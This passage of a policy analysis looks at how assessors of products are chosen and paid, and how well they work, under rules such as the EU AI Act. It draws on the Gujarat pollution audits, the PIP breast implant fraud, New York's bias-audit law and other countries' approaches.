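Some of the best evidence on this incentive comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there and published the results in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians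 repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a hiring tool, though repeat measurements would work well for face matching.

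### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a European notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and visited it regularly, but PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. The company's founder admitted that staff had hidden the unapproved silicone from TÜV Rheinland, which announced its visits in advance.

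Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud by showing which silicone the company was buying. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But once a body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and left the question of when patients can claim damages from them to national law.

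Schmitt lost her case in Germany. French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent in other cases. More than a decade after the fraud came to light, women in different countries had received different answers about who owed them compensation.

The 2017 ruling interpreted the old medical device rules. The current rules require an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests of sample devices, but the AI Act has no such rule. Its Annex VII otherwise resembles Module H1 but does not mention the unexpected visits that Module H1 expressly allows. A court might therefore interpret a notified body's duties under the AI Act as narrowly as in 2017.

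A software provider could commit much the same fraud by showing the notified body one model and selling another. The company's invoices could again reveal it, since a provider that claims to use an expensive rented model should be receiving bills for it. A notified body that checks the bills against the technical file, and compares the hash of the assessed model with the hash of a customer's copy, would do more than the court required of TÜV Rheinland. Both checks are inexpensive, and notifying authorities could expect them as part of a competent audit.

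### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law bars auditors who helped to develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor pays for the audit. Auditors need no accreditation, and a tool does not have to reach any particular score.

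*Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use the tools the law covers, and others may have decided that it does not apply to them because a person makes the final decision. The paper calls the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

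The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Few applicants know that software ranked them, and even fewer know whether that software was audited.

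New York's law created a market for audits, but no regulator was able to check who needed one. The EU, by contrast, requires no outside auditor for the hiring tool but gives authorities access to the company's documentation. An authority that waits for complaints would probably hear as little as New York's did, and it would learn more by checking even a modest random sample of files each year.

### Other ways to choose and pay assessors

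Supporters of private assessors can point to their decades of experience with lifts, boilers and electrical goods. Private assessors can recruit specialists faster than most governments, work across borders and expand when demand grows. They also risk losing their designation, insurance cover and reputation if they approve a dangerous product. This last argument is weakened by the case of TÜV Rheinland, which certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and is still a notified body for medical devices.

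Public laboratories don't need to keep customers. NIST's face recognition tests show how much trust a neutral public laboratory can earn when a task has clear answers. However, a government may want to buy the product being assessed, as with face matching for the police. A public laboratory with a fixed budget can also have as long a queue as a private body, and its mistakes would affect every provider at once.

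Under an assignment system, a public authority would choose the private body, as on the AI Office route, and the provider would pay a fixed fee. This would retain private-sector capacity while preventing providers from shopping around for an assessor. The Gujarat experiment suggests combining assignment with repeat tests. If an authority retested one in ten certified face-matching systems, an assessor who overlooked a serious fault would run a real risk of being caught, and the retests would cost much less than testing every system twice.

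Liability is a useful addition to checks on assessors when the harm is physical injury, but a poor substitute for those checks when the assessors work on biometric systems. If victims could sue a careless assessor, its insurer would have a reason to demand better work, but they could sue only after the harm had happened. The claims over PIP breast implants took years even though patients could show what was inside their bodies. A passenger whom police stopped because of a false match would have to prove that the notified body was negligent and that a proper assessment would have prevented the match. A rejected job applicant may never learn that they have grounds for a claim.

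South Korea and the United Kingdom rely less on compulsory outside assessment than the EU does. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, companies decide for themselves whether their system counts as "high-impact" and can ask the science ministry to confirm it. Companies should try to obtain certification, and public bodies are to favor certified products, but the country has no general equivalent of the EU's notified bodies. The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Its existing regulators supervise AI in their own sectors, so a medical device may need an outside assessor while a hiring tool does not. In 2025 the British government published a plan to develop AI assurance as a profession, starting with skills and ethical standards. Both countries avoid the EU's shortage of designated bodies, but buyers there have less assurance that an assessor has met any legal standard.

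### When assessors and authorities disagree

Suppose a French notified body certifies the face-matching system, and a German authority finds that it misidentifies too many passengers. The certificate does not bind the German authority, which can order the company to correct the system or stop selling it in Germany. The authority must inform the notified body of the problem, but the notified body cannot veto the order. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the German measure was justified, normally within six months of receiving notice of it.

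The gas appliance should cause fewer conflicts of this kind. The same authority normally enforces both the gas appliance rules and the AI Act for these products, so it can weigh a gas leak against a software fault. If it concludes that the notified body did poor work, it can require corrections to the product, but only the notifying authority or the Commission can act against the body's designation.

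For systems under the AI Office's supervision, national authorities cannot overrule the office or act in its place. An authority that suspects a violation can send the office a reasoned request. The office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. A company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

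A provider can appeal a notified body's decision, since the Act requires an appeal procedure. It can then apply to another body. Notified bodies must tell one another about the certificates they refuse, so the next body at least knows to ask why the first one refused.
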